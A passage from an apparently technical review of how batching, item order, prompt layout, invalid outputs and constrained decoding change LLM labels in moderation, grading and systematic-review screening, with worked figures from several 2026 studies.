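| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 | – | – |
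| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 | – | – |
| GLM-4 32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 | – | – |

On harm and grading, new batches changed 11% to 22% of the smaller models' decisions, which is 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than any trivial change did. For the larger models, they changed 6% to 15%, or 4.2 to 9.1 points more. The grading prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own, but the grades still depended on which answers shared the prompt.

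One student correctly wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". Qwen3-4B graded the answer correct when it was the only one in the prompt, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third. In the first batch, it gave "partially correct" a probability that rounded to 1.00, and renaming the keys or rewording the instruction did not change the grade. A teacher who repeated or paraphrased that prompt would have had no reason to doubt the result.

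Star ratings were much more stable. The written rating changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, so only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. The task is also easy, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for harm and grading. AUC here is the probability that a model rates a random positive item above a random negative one. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar had required that the excess over the trivial changes be clearly more than 2 points. All five smaller models met this standard on grading, and none did on stars.

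Items that a model labeled with high confidence flipped less often, but some still did. On the harm and grading tasks, 14% to 38% of the items that a model had labeled with low confidence when labeling them alone flipped, depending on the model and task. Among high-confidence items, 6% to 21% flipped.

A check against human labels would have missed most of this. For the five smaller models, the AUC on harm and grading changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 when they labeled items in batches instead of alone. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in search. Models scored passages for relevance to a query, 20 per prompt, and a system kept those above a cut-off. Five of the models ranked passages almost equally well (within 0.010 on a scale up to 1). But when Frohmann and colleagues reshuffled the passages, the overlap between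 the sets kept using a model's scores ranged from 0.84 for the most stable of the five to 0.66 for the least stable, where 1 means identical sets.

### Separating order, slot and membership

A new partition changes an item's slot, its neighbours, and the order of those neighbours all at once. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar compared each partition with four rearrangements. The last column shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's harm decisions that changed, averaged over the three partitions.

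| Rearrangement | Order of neighbours | Slot | Neighbours | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | new | same | same | 9.3 |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.8 |
| Keep the slot, new neighbours | new | same | new | 13.0 |
| New random partition | new | new | new | 14.9 |

A new partition and a reordered batch both change the slot and the order, but only the new partition changes the neighbours. The difference between them, 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points, is therefore the effect of *membership*, meaning which items share the prompt. In the same way, the effect of the slot is 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points.

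A simple average over the items that kept their slots in the first rearrangement understates the effect of order. Only five items per batch kept their slots, and one of them was always the first item, which was unusually stable. Across the five smaller models, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot when the other items moved, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other four. The average gives the first slot a fifth of the weight, although only one item in 25 is first in its batch. With the right weights, order accounts for 69% of the 14.9 points, or about 10.3. The remaining 0.6 points or so come from an interaction, in which the effect of a slot depends on the neighbours.

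Across the five smaller models and the two harder tasks, the order of the neighbours accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips, the slot for 5% to 17%, and membership for 0% to 14%. Most flips therefore come from a pure layout change, in which an item keeps its place and its neighbours but the neighbours' order changes. Shuffling comments within fixed batches is a good test for the newspaper, because in these experiments it changed at least 86% as many decisions as a completely new partition did.

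The evidence that batch membership affects decisions was weaker at first. The measure Xie and Alanwar had chosen in advance overstated the effect because it gave the first slot too much weight, and after correction the result was borderline by their own standard. They then ran every batch from two partitions in nine different orders. Decisions differed 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more often between batches with different members than between two orders of the same batch, and the difference was statistically clear for all five models on both tasks. The effect is small, but a majority vote over several orders of the same batch cannot remove it.

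### Editing a half-finished answer

In normal use, changing a comment's neighbours changes both their texts and their labels. Xie and Alanwar separated the two influences by interrupting the model.

Suppose the newspaper's model has labeled comments 1 to 4 and is about to label comment 5. The experimenter replaces the first four labels with others but leaves all the comments unchanged, and the model recomputes the probabilities for the label of comment 5. If the decision changes, the earlier labels must have caused it, because nothing else is different. In the opposite edit, the experimenter keeps the four labels and replaces the texts of the other comments.

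Xie and Alanwar did this with 200 items per task. They placed each item in the thirteenth slot of a batch of 25 and, separately, in the last slot. Without any edit, the procedure reproduced the model's original label in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases on the harm and grading tasks. The ranges below cover the five smaller models on those two tasks.

| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier labels taken from another batch | 7–23% |
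| Neighbours' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier labels, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier labels replaced with those the same items get alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier labels lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced with a dash | 12–41% |

Both the texts and the earlier labels clearly affect the model's decisions, but their separate contributions in an ordinary batch are harder to measure. Swapping only one of them can pair a text with a label the model would rarely give it, such as a friendly comment labeled as a threat. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, swapping both changed fewer decisions than either swap alone, so some of the effect of a single swap may come from this mismatch.

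The other texts in a batch can affect a label even when no earlier labels are present. Xie and Alanwar had first noticed the problem in a commercial model for moderating Chinese video comments, which received 16 comments per request but did not write its labels one after another. Grouping the comments by topic instead of in file order changed 6.7% of decisions on one test set and 8.7% on another. By comparison, two runs of identical batches differed on 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions. People who sort comments by article or date before batching them probably don't realize that they are making a similar choice.

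Models that process each part of a request separately avoid both influences. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that answer several fixed-format questions about a text in one request. Feng asked each question alone, reversed the question order, and replaced the other questions, among other changes. Nineteen models passed every test because they handle each question separately. The other two, which read the questions together, passed only 68% and 71% of the tests. Feng batched questions about one text, while Xie and Alanwar batched items, but the failures have the same cause.

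### Labels from batches and labels from single items

Xie and Alanwar found that the typical label an item gets across many batches often differs from the label it gets alone. On harm and grading, 10.9% to 19.8% of items got a different decision in a single random batch than they got alone. When the decision was instead the majority from fifteen random batches, it still differed for 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Repetition removed only about a fifth of the disagreement, so random variation between batches does not explain most of it.

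Some of this disagreement comes from a general shift in strictness. Gemma 4 E4B rated 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them one at a time and only 31% in batches. After Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that both methods flagged the same share, the disagreement between the fifteen-batch majority and the single-item decision fell from 17.8% to 8.9%. The adjustment reduced disagreement much less for most other combinations of model and task, so batching must have raised the scores of some items and lowered those of others.

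The shift may also affect some groups more than others, and its direction depends on the model. In a second, partly overlapping sample of comments, Gemma 4 E4B flagged 58% of the comments that target a race when it rated them alone and 35% when it rated them in batches. GLM-4 9B flagged 49% alone and 55% in batches. Xie and Alanwar give no margins of error for these differences.

Small batches don't solve the problem. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item ones, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty. Larger models were somewhat less affected overall, but not consistently. With 25 items per prompt, 5.8% to 17.9% of the larger models' decisions differed from their single-item ones, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for the smaller models. However, Qwen3-32B's decisions flipped between partitions more often than Qwen3-14B's on both tasks.

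When the fifteen-batch majority and the single-item decision differed, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. These results therefore do not justify treating the single-item label as the right one. A single-item label is easier to explain to the person who wrote the comment, because other items cannot affect it.

### Screening studies for systematic reviews

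Researchers writing a systematic review have to read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to include. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models do this for five software engineering reviews, with 6,642 candidate studies in total. Each prompt contained either one study or a batch of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

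The direction of the changes depended on how many studies were relevant. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of studies that each model included.

| Share of relevant studies | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may tend to include a moderate number of studies in each batch. In the second review, a random batch of 20 contains 0.7 relevant studies on average, so many batches have none, and the model may include one anyway. In the last review, about half of each batch is relevant, and the model may include too few. Judging by the figures, about 78 of Llama's 80 changed decisions in that review went from inclusion to exclusion. The explanation is plausible, but only one of the five reviews was balanced,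 and the design cannot separate this cause from others.

The second review also shows how an overall score can hide changes in individual decisions. With batching, Llama's F2 score, a version of the F1 score that gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, rose from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. Llama added 101 studies, of which only 29 were relevant. It also dropped 13 studies that it had included when classifying them one at a time, and all 13 were relevant. A review team might still accept reading 72 more irrelevant abstracts for a net gain of 16 relevant studies.

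Hida and colleagues used a single arrangement of the batches and did not repeat identical runs, so they have no direct estimate of the noise floor. In another test, they added a sentence to the batch prompts stating what share of the studies was relevant, and none of the 6,642 decisions changed, which suggests that the noise floor was low for Llama. The added sentence also did not correct the drift in the balanced review, even though it gave the true share.

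Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested much larger batches in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, using 790 references from a medical review, 93 of them relevant. According to Hida and colleagues, GPT-5-mini found a stable share of the relevant references in that study up to batches of about 150 to 200, and then the share fell sharply. As in Pipal and colleagues' study, a stable total does not show that the model found the same references each time.

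### One answer about a whole set

Sometimes a task doesn't require a label for each item. For example, the newspaper might paste in all of a day's comments and ask whether more of them support the new bus line or oppose it. Separability is the wrong standard for this question because the answer should depend on every comment. Shuffling the comments still shouldn't change the answer, since a majority is the same in any order. The answer is also harder to check, because the model returns one word and no labels for individual comments.

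Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave questions of this kind to 15 models. The models had to say which of two labels was more common in a set of up to 2,000 short texts. In one task they judged whether more sentences used "java" for the island or for the programming language, and in another whether more film-review phrases were positive or negative. Chen and colleagues used only texts that two of the models had classified correctly when given one text at a time.

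In the main test, 1,100 of the 2,000 texts had one label and 900 had the other. The margin looks thin, but careful counting would make an error almost impossible. A model that classified each text independently with 90% accuracy would assign the majority label to

1,100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.1 = 1,080

texts on average. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 13.4, so the expected count is six standard deviations above a tie at 1,000. The chance of naming the wrong majority would be about one in a billion.

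Chen and colleagues ordered each set in seven ways. One order was random. In four others, the majority-label texts formed one block at the beginning, middle or end, or two blocks, one at each end. In the last two, the labels alternated, and the 200 surplus texts were either in the middle or at both ends.

For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and the worst order. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano, and about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick and one of the Gemma models. These figures leave out invalid answers, and two of the models gave so many of those that few valid answers remain to compare. Choosing the best and worst of seven orders exaggerates the gap somewhat, because most orders had only 30 runs per model and chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 20 points.

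But models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle. Chance would not produce such a consistent direction. On two of the tasks, Qwen3-4B was always right when the majority came first and almost never right when it came in the middle or at the end, as if its answer depended only on the opening texts. The effect was still visible with only 100 texts.

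Four of the models produced readable reasoning before they answered, and Chen and colleagues read all 222 traces that led to a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive texts from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. In one trace, gpt-oss-120b looked at ten sentences about "java", found five of each kind, and guessed. In another, it listed 550 names of people, noticed that text 551 was a place, and assumed that the remaining 1,450 texts were all places. It never mentioned the second block of people, which began at text 1,451.

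DeepSeek-V4-Flash went further in one case and labeled 500 texts individually. Their labels alternated strictly, as did those of the last hundred texts, so it answered that there was a tie, but the surplus that decided the question was in the middle. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made the same mistake on mathematics problems after solving the first 40 and then checking every fiftieth one. The checks found four even answers in a row that were inconsistent with strict alternation, but it still concluded that the pattern held.

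Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the 2,000 texts each trace mentioned by number, this time including correct answers. About 82% of the traces mentioned fewer than a quarter of the texts, and about 70% of those led to the right answer. Only 30 traces mentioned every text, and 29 of them were right. A trace need not list everything a model has processed, so these counts are indirect evidence, but they fit the accuracy figures well. The model often seems to skip most of the items, which would be a different failure from the one in labeling tasks, where it writes a label for every item but is influenced by the neighbouring items.

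Changing the instructions did not help much. Chen and colleagues told three models to use every text, suggested counting in groups, or had the models write their own instructions first, and gaps of 43 to 74 points remained. They also raised the output limit for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. More of the texts then appeared in its traces, but accuracy on valid answers hardly changed, and the gap between the best and worst orders fell only from 62 to 50 points.

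## Answers that break the required format

An *invalid answer* is an output from which a program cannot read a permitted label. Most layout tests produce some invalid answers, and the flip rate depends on how the tester handles them. When Chen and colleagues compared the best and worst orders for each model, they excluded invalid answers, which made up 95% of the answers from one of their 15 models.

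### Kinds of failure

The model is supposed to answer the newspaper's prompt with six lines, each giving a comment's number and two labels. The table lists ways a model can break this format. The broken-JSON example assumes that the newspaper had instead asked for JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data.

| Failure | Example | What a program can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Label outside the list | "4: MILDLY RUDE, NOT HATE" | The hate-speech label |
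| Two labels for one question | "5: OFFENSIVE, HATE or NOT HATE" | The offensiveness label |
| Explanation in place of a label | "5: It depends on who 'they' are." | Nothing for comment 5 |
| Missing item | No line for comment 4 | The other five comments |
| Duplicated item | Two lines numbered 3, with different labels | The other five comments |
| Misaligned numbers | The labels for comment 5 on line 4 | Six readable lines, some of them wrong |
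| Broken JSON | {"id": 2, "labels": ["OFFENSIVE", "NOT HATE"} | Everything or nothing, depending on the program |
| Refusal | "I can't help with hateful content." | Nothing |
| Answer cut off by the token limit | The output stops after "4: OFFEN" | The first three comments |

Misaligned numbers are the most dangerous of these because the output looks correct. Suppose the model skips the third comment in a batch of 25 and gives each later comment the label of the next one. If a tenth of the comments are hate speech, randomly ordered, about 18% of the shifted labels will be wrong (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A tester comparing two layouts would count these errors as flips.

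Batching also makes failures occur in groups. A missing bracket can leave 25 comments unlabeled if the program rejects the whole answer. A token limit always cuts off the end of the batch, so shuffling the comments changes which ones go unlabeled.

### Wrong format and wrong label

The first of Halterman and Keith's seven tests is the *legal-label test*, which checks whether any label from the codebook appears in the output. Three of their four models did well on it with the Pakistan codebook. Halterman and Keith then read a sample of Mistral-7B's outputs for each of their three codebooks and assigned each output to one category.

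| | Pakistan (12 categories) | US protests (8) | Party manifestos (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 24 | 50 | 62 |
| Correct | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Broke the format | 0% | 2% | 45% |
| One permitted label, but wrong | 50% | 26% | 29% |

The remaining outputs had other problems, such as errors in the original human labels. With the Pakistan codebook, the model always followed the format but chose the wrong label for half of the reports. A perfect score on the legal-label test is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply the codebook.

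The 45% figure is rough. A Wilson interval for 62 outputs runs from 33% to 57%. The sample also covered 50 different categories, which a simple random draw would be unlikely to do, so rare categories probably make up a larger share of the sample than of the manifestos.

Some of these outputs failed in both ways. One manifesto promised immediate permanent residency to new spouses, which belongs under MINORITY_GROUPS. The model returned a made-up label, IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW_SPOUSES_POSITIVE, probably because it failed to match the promise to an existing category. For a passage about financial support for poor students, it returned "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE", followed by an explanation. This output would pass the legal-label test. A program that takes the first permitted label, as Halterman and Keith's did, would record WELFARE_POSITIVE, although the codebook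 excludes education from that category.

The program that reads the labels can also make mistakes. Halterman and Keith's program found PROTEST inside the output COUNTER_PROTEST. The newspaper would have the same problem if its program searched each line for HATE, because NOT HATE contains that word.

Models can also give correct answers in the wrong format. In two runs of the mathematics tests in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), a Qwen model solved most of the problems but wrote an extra backslash in front of its answers. The parsing program could not read them, so almost no answers were both correct and readable.

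Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They had eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news texts into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object with the label, a short supporting quotation and three telling phrases. They wrote one prompt and three paraphrases of it, and ran each three times. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained readable JSON for four of the models. The last column shows how often the paraphrases gave the same label as the original prompt, including labels recovered from broken JSON.

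| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 91–93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94–95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 83–94 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20–35 |

Two of the paraphrases broke most of Qwen's JSON but hardly affected its choice of category. In one answer about golf, Qwen gave the right label, Sports, but left out the square brackets around the three phrases. Some of the broken JSON may come from the limit of 150 tokens per answer, whose effect Maiti and Chowdhury did not examine separately. They conclude that Olmo's labels were unstable too. But even repeated runs of the original prompt agreed on only 34% of Olmo's labels, about the same as the share of texts with readable JSON, so missing labels probably explain most of the disagreement.

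How many answers count as valid also depends on how strict the program is. With the original prompt, 97.1% of Mistral's outputs contained readable JSON. Only 43.2% met all the rules about the label, the quotation and the phrases, and 15.2% contained only JSON.

### Prompts and token limits

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested how the prompt affects *compliance*, the share of outputs from which they could read a valid answer. For most tasks, they used 16 prompts that varied in four ways, none of which is a layout change: whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or for numerical scores, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was of normal length or concise.

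Asking for scores instead of labels usually lowered compliance with the required format. When Falcon-7B judged how one tweet responded to a rumor in another, compliance was 71.9% with labels and 16.8% with scores. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on news headlines, the figures were 99.9% and 88.4%. A person could easily understand some of the invalid answers. In one, ChatGPT wrote "90%" and "10%" where the scoring program required decimals that add up to 1.

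Adding definitions of the nine categories lowered the compliance of Google's PaLM2 on news headlines from 40.4% to 0.7%. The model often refused to answer, in one case with the reply that it was "only a language model". Asking for an explanation raised Falcon's compliance on the rumor task from 33.8% to 54.9%, but the same request led ChatGPT to label 34% more texts as neutral. A prompt change that brings more answers into the required format can therefore also change the labels. The published version of the study, *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), adds GPT-4o and again finds that asking for scores reduces compliance and accuracy. All of these models are now old, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

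Newer models can fail because they write too much before answering. In Chen and colleagues' test with 2,000 texts, models had at most 20,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Four of the 15 models always gave a valid answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 88.9% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 95.2%, mostly because they ran out of tokens. Nearly 30% of the outputs from one Gemma model did not contain the answer in the required form, and the mathematics problems exceeded gpt-oss-120b's input limit. No order of the texts consistently led to more invalid answers.

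Raising the limit to 100,000 tokens reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's invalid rate from 33.7% to 1.1%. The share of all runs with a correct answer rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. If the runs that had already produced an answer stayed about as accurate as before, about 71% of the newly answered runs were correct, compared with 75% of the others. Most of the sets in the newly answered runs were apparently not much harder for the model, which just needed more tokens to answer.

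### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose the newspaper classifies 1,000 comments for hate speech under two layouts. Layout A yields 1,000 readable labels and layout B yields 900, of which 90 differ from A's. Among the readable pairs, the flip rate is 90/900, or 10%. For the other 100 comments, nobody knows what label B would have given. If all of them had matched A's labels, the flip rate over all comments would be 90/1,000, or 9%. If none had, it would be 190/1,000, or 19%. In general,

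D/N ≤ F ≤ (D + M)/N

where N is the number of items, D the number of readable pairs that differ, and M the number of items without a readable label under at least one layout. The distance between the bounds is the share of such items. The share flagged has similar bounds. If B labels 150 of the 900 readable comments as hate speech, its share over all comments is between 15% and 25%.

Testers usually want one number, and each way of getting it requires an assumption. The table uses a hypothetical case in which A had labeled 30 of the 100 missing comments HATE, and a second attempt produces 60 readable labels, 24 of which differ from A's.

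| Rule | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the invalid answers | 90/900 | 10.0% |
| Retry once, then drop the rest | (90 + 24)/960 | 11.9% |
| Use NOT HATE as a default label | (90 + 30)/1,000 | 12.0% |
| Count every invalid answer as a flip | (90 + 100)/1,000 | 19.0% |

Dropping the missing labels is safe only if the comments that B failed on would flip as often as the rest. They may well be harder, because a model is more likely to hedge or add an explanation when a comment is ambiguous, like the one about people who "come here and ruin everything". If 40% of the 100 missing labels would have flipped, the true rate is 13% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%), and dropping them understates it by almost a quarter. A layout that often fails on difficult comments can look more stable than one that labels them all, since mostly easy comments remain in the comparison.

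A default label produces a complete data set, but it is a poor choice when the model refuses to answer. If the model refuses to label the most hateful comments, a default of NOT HATE would mislabel them.

Retrying helps if the failures are accidental. Under greedy decoding, a second attempt mostly repeats the first, and rewording the prompt creates a new test condition. Even with some randomness, the same texts may fail again. In Maiti and Chowdhury's test, Olmo produced readable JSON for 38.2% of texts in an average run of the original prompt, and apparently 34.7% of texts succeeded in all three runs. Three attempts would therefore have yielded readable JSON for at most 45% of texts. Chen and colleagues allowed up to three attempts, so their invalid rates exclude failures that a retry fixed.

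Researchers who don't drop invalid answers usually count them as wrong when calculating accuracy. Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy on valid answers only, and on news headlines PaLM2 scored 62% and ChatGPT 61%. But averaged over the prompts, PaLM2 gave a valid answer for only about 21% of the headlines, and ChatGPT for about 94%. If invalid answers were counted as wrong, PaLM2's accuracy would be roughly 13% and ChatGPT's roughly 57%.

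Counting invalid answers as wrong can distort a stability test in the other direction. The next table gives both versions of Chen and colleagues' results for five models, with the gap between the best and worst order in percentage points.

| Model | Invalid (%) | Accuracy, valid only (%) | Accuracy, invalid as wrong (%) | Gap, valid only | Gap, invalid as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
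| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 28.1 | 64.0 | 45.9 | 91.1 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.0 | 79.8 | 47.8 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9 | 78.6 | 9.3 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 95.2 | 36.1 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 6.7 |

MiniMax M2.7 is the most order-sensitive of the 15 models by one rule and the least by the other. Neither ranking means much, because the model gave only about 13 valid answers in 270 runs, and a model that almost never gives a valid answer will do equally badly in every order. Any measure of stability therefore has to be reported with the invalid rate for each layout.

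### Constrained decoding

Software can also prevent invalid answers while the model is writing. In *constrained decoding*, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

P′(t) = P(t) / Z if token t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at that point. Suppose each label is one token, and the model assigns 0.30 to HATE, 0.25 to NOT_HATE, and 0.45 to tokens that would begin a refusal or an explanation. Then Z is 0.55, and dividing by Z raises HATE to about 0.55 and NOT_HATE to about 0.45. *Schema-enforced output* applies the same method to a whole JSON object. The schema lists the fields, the permitted values and, if the user specifies it, the number of entries.

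In the example, HATE remains 1.2 times as probable as NOT_HATE. If moving the codebook makes NOT_HATE the more probable label, the constrained label will change too.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a constraint cannot make the correct answer less probable, provided that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. This is because the constraint only divides that answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1. The same holds for every permitted wrong answer. If the model gives the correct label with probability 0.5, gives the wrong label with 0.2 and breaks the format with 0.3, the constraint raises the probability of a correct label to 0.71 and that of a wrong label to 0.29. This is an improvement if the newspaper counts unreadable answers as errors. But if an editor would otherwise read those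 comments, the constraint replaces 30 human decisions in every hundred with 21 correct labels and 9 wrong ones.

Labels of several tokens can cause a worse problem. Suppose the model begins its answer with HATE with probability 0.4, with NOT with probability 0.5, and with something else with probability 0.1. After NOT, it continues with SURE with probability 0.8 and with HATE with probability 0.2. Without a constraint, the answer HATE has a probability of 0.4 and NOT HATE only 0.1. A constraint that permits only these two labels still allows NOT as the first token, but then forces HATE after it. The probability of NOT HATE rises to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so greedy decoding returns NOT HATE where the unconstrained model would have answered NOT SURE. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) analyses this kind of distortion and finds that it depends on how much probability the model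 gave to valid continuations. The paper proposes letting the model write a free draft first, then applying the constraint to a second answer based on that draft. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters.

Earlier research often found that constraints lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trace most of that loss to comparisons in which the prompt and output format also differed. When they kept both the same, constraints helped. In a task of joining the last letters of several names, six Qwen models gained 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

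Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, checked form and content separately, using five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 14 tasks. All outputs matched the schema under constrained decoding, compared with 79% to 100% without it. Some content errors also disappeared. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers got every price right under the constraint. Other content errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one action, not both. Another model included the email, but its text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

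The newspaper could write a schema that requires exactly six entries, numbered 1 to 6, each with one permitted label per question. This would rule out missing and duplicated comments, invented labels and broken JSON, provided the answer is not cut off. It would not stop the model from putting the label for comment 5 in entry 4. A schema can also set the order in which the model writes its labels, so a tester who reverses the questions must also reverse the schema's fields.

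Halterman and Keith tried a looser method that made tokens from the prompt more probable. It helped slightly with the manifestos and not at all with the other two codebooks. The slowdown from constraints varies with the software. In Chavan's test, one program slowed most models by less than 4%. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, constrained runs on school mathematics took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as runs with a simple prompt.

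None of these experiments compared layouts with and without a constraint. In the example with 1,000 comments, a constraint would fill in layout B's 100 missing labels and give a single flip rate instead of a range of 9% to 19%. But some of the new labels could be little better than guesses. One of Chen and colleagues' models, Qwen3.6-Plus, had to give a final answer even when it had used up its reasoning tokens, which happened in 14% of its runs. Those answers all counted as valid, but only 56.4% of them were right, compared with 78.4% of the rest.

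## What a changed answer does and does not show

Suppose the newspaper moves its codebook below the comments, 30 of 200 hate-speech labels change, and repeated runs of the old prompt account for only a few of the changes. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't really follow the codebook. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. Both prompts state the same task.
2. A classifier that applied the stated definitions to each comment alone would give the same labels under both prompts.
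3. The labels differ by more than the variation between identical runs.

It follows that some labels depend on something other than the definitions and the comment. But a model can depend on both the codebook and the layout, and the argument doesn't show which of two conflicting labels is wrong. Its premises can also be false.

### Prompts that leave the task open

Two prompts can contain the same words and still leave the model's task unclear. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that unclear prompts cause much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to the models. A minimal prompt in this literature may be a film review followed by "Sentiment:", with no instruction or list of labels.

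For each of three tasks, Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave brief instructions, using six versions of Llama. With Llama 3.1 8B, instructions raised mean accuracy on film reviews from 69.2% to 85.4% and lowered the standard deviation across the ten prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On exam questions, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points. For these figures, the model's answer was chosen by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels. When the model had to write its answer after a minimal prompt, it named the right sentiment for only 4.1% of the reviews, because it often wrote something else, such as more text about the film.

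With minimal prompts, the model often gave the permitted labels probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. Picking the larger of two such numbers is a poor way to measure how the model judges a review, and a trivial edit can easily reverse the result. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In the middle layers, these classifiers did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with instructions. The model had apparently processed the review well enough, and the unclear request caused problems mostly in the last layers.

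Instructions did not always help. With Llama 3.2 3B, they lowered accuracy on film reviews from 82.6% to 77.6% and more than doubled the standard deviation. On news topics, they lowered accuracy for all three base models. The study varied wording rather than layout, and measured the spread in accuracy rather than changes in individual answers.

Missing instructions can't explain the main results on layout, since those prompts had definitions and lists of labels, but the definitions could still have smaller gaps. The codebook that didn't specify whether a date counts as a number allowed two answers, and the newspaper's codebook doesn't make clear who "they" refers to in comment 5. If the definitions allow either label, a flip still shows that something other than the definitions determined the label, but the remedy is to complete the codebook.

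### Content and presentation

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, go further and suggest that sensitivity to presentation is mostly a sign of prompts with little detail or small models. They used three codebooks from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk in chat messages, and the other two grade how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows. Two GPT-5.4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models classified the messages using either the full codebook or one-line descriptions of the categories.

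The codebook's content made a large difference when the concept was technical. On one of the reasoning tasks, the full codebook raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3%. For promises, which most people can recognise without a codebook, accuracy hardly changed (73.2% and 74.2%). With the full codebook, changes of format, such as using plain text instead of headings and bullet points, had little effect. They changed accuracy significantly in only 2 of 48 comparisons, compared with 12 of 48 when the prompt used one-line descriptions.

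Çelebi and Penczynski infer that stability under such changes is a sign of a well-specified prompt, but their measure is too coarse to support that for individual labels. They applied McNemar's test to whether each answer was right, with a threshold of p < 0.001. If a new format changed the answers to 49 of the 493 messages in one task from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the test would detect this only with a split of about 37 to 12 or more lopsided, a 5-point change in accuracy. The test would miss a 25 to 24 split. It would also miss the effect of the codebook reversal in the study by He and colleagues, which changed about a fifth of the labels but hardly changed accuracy.

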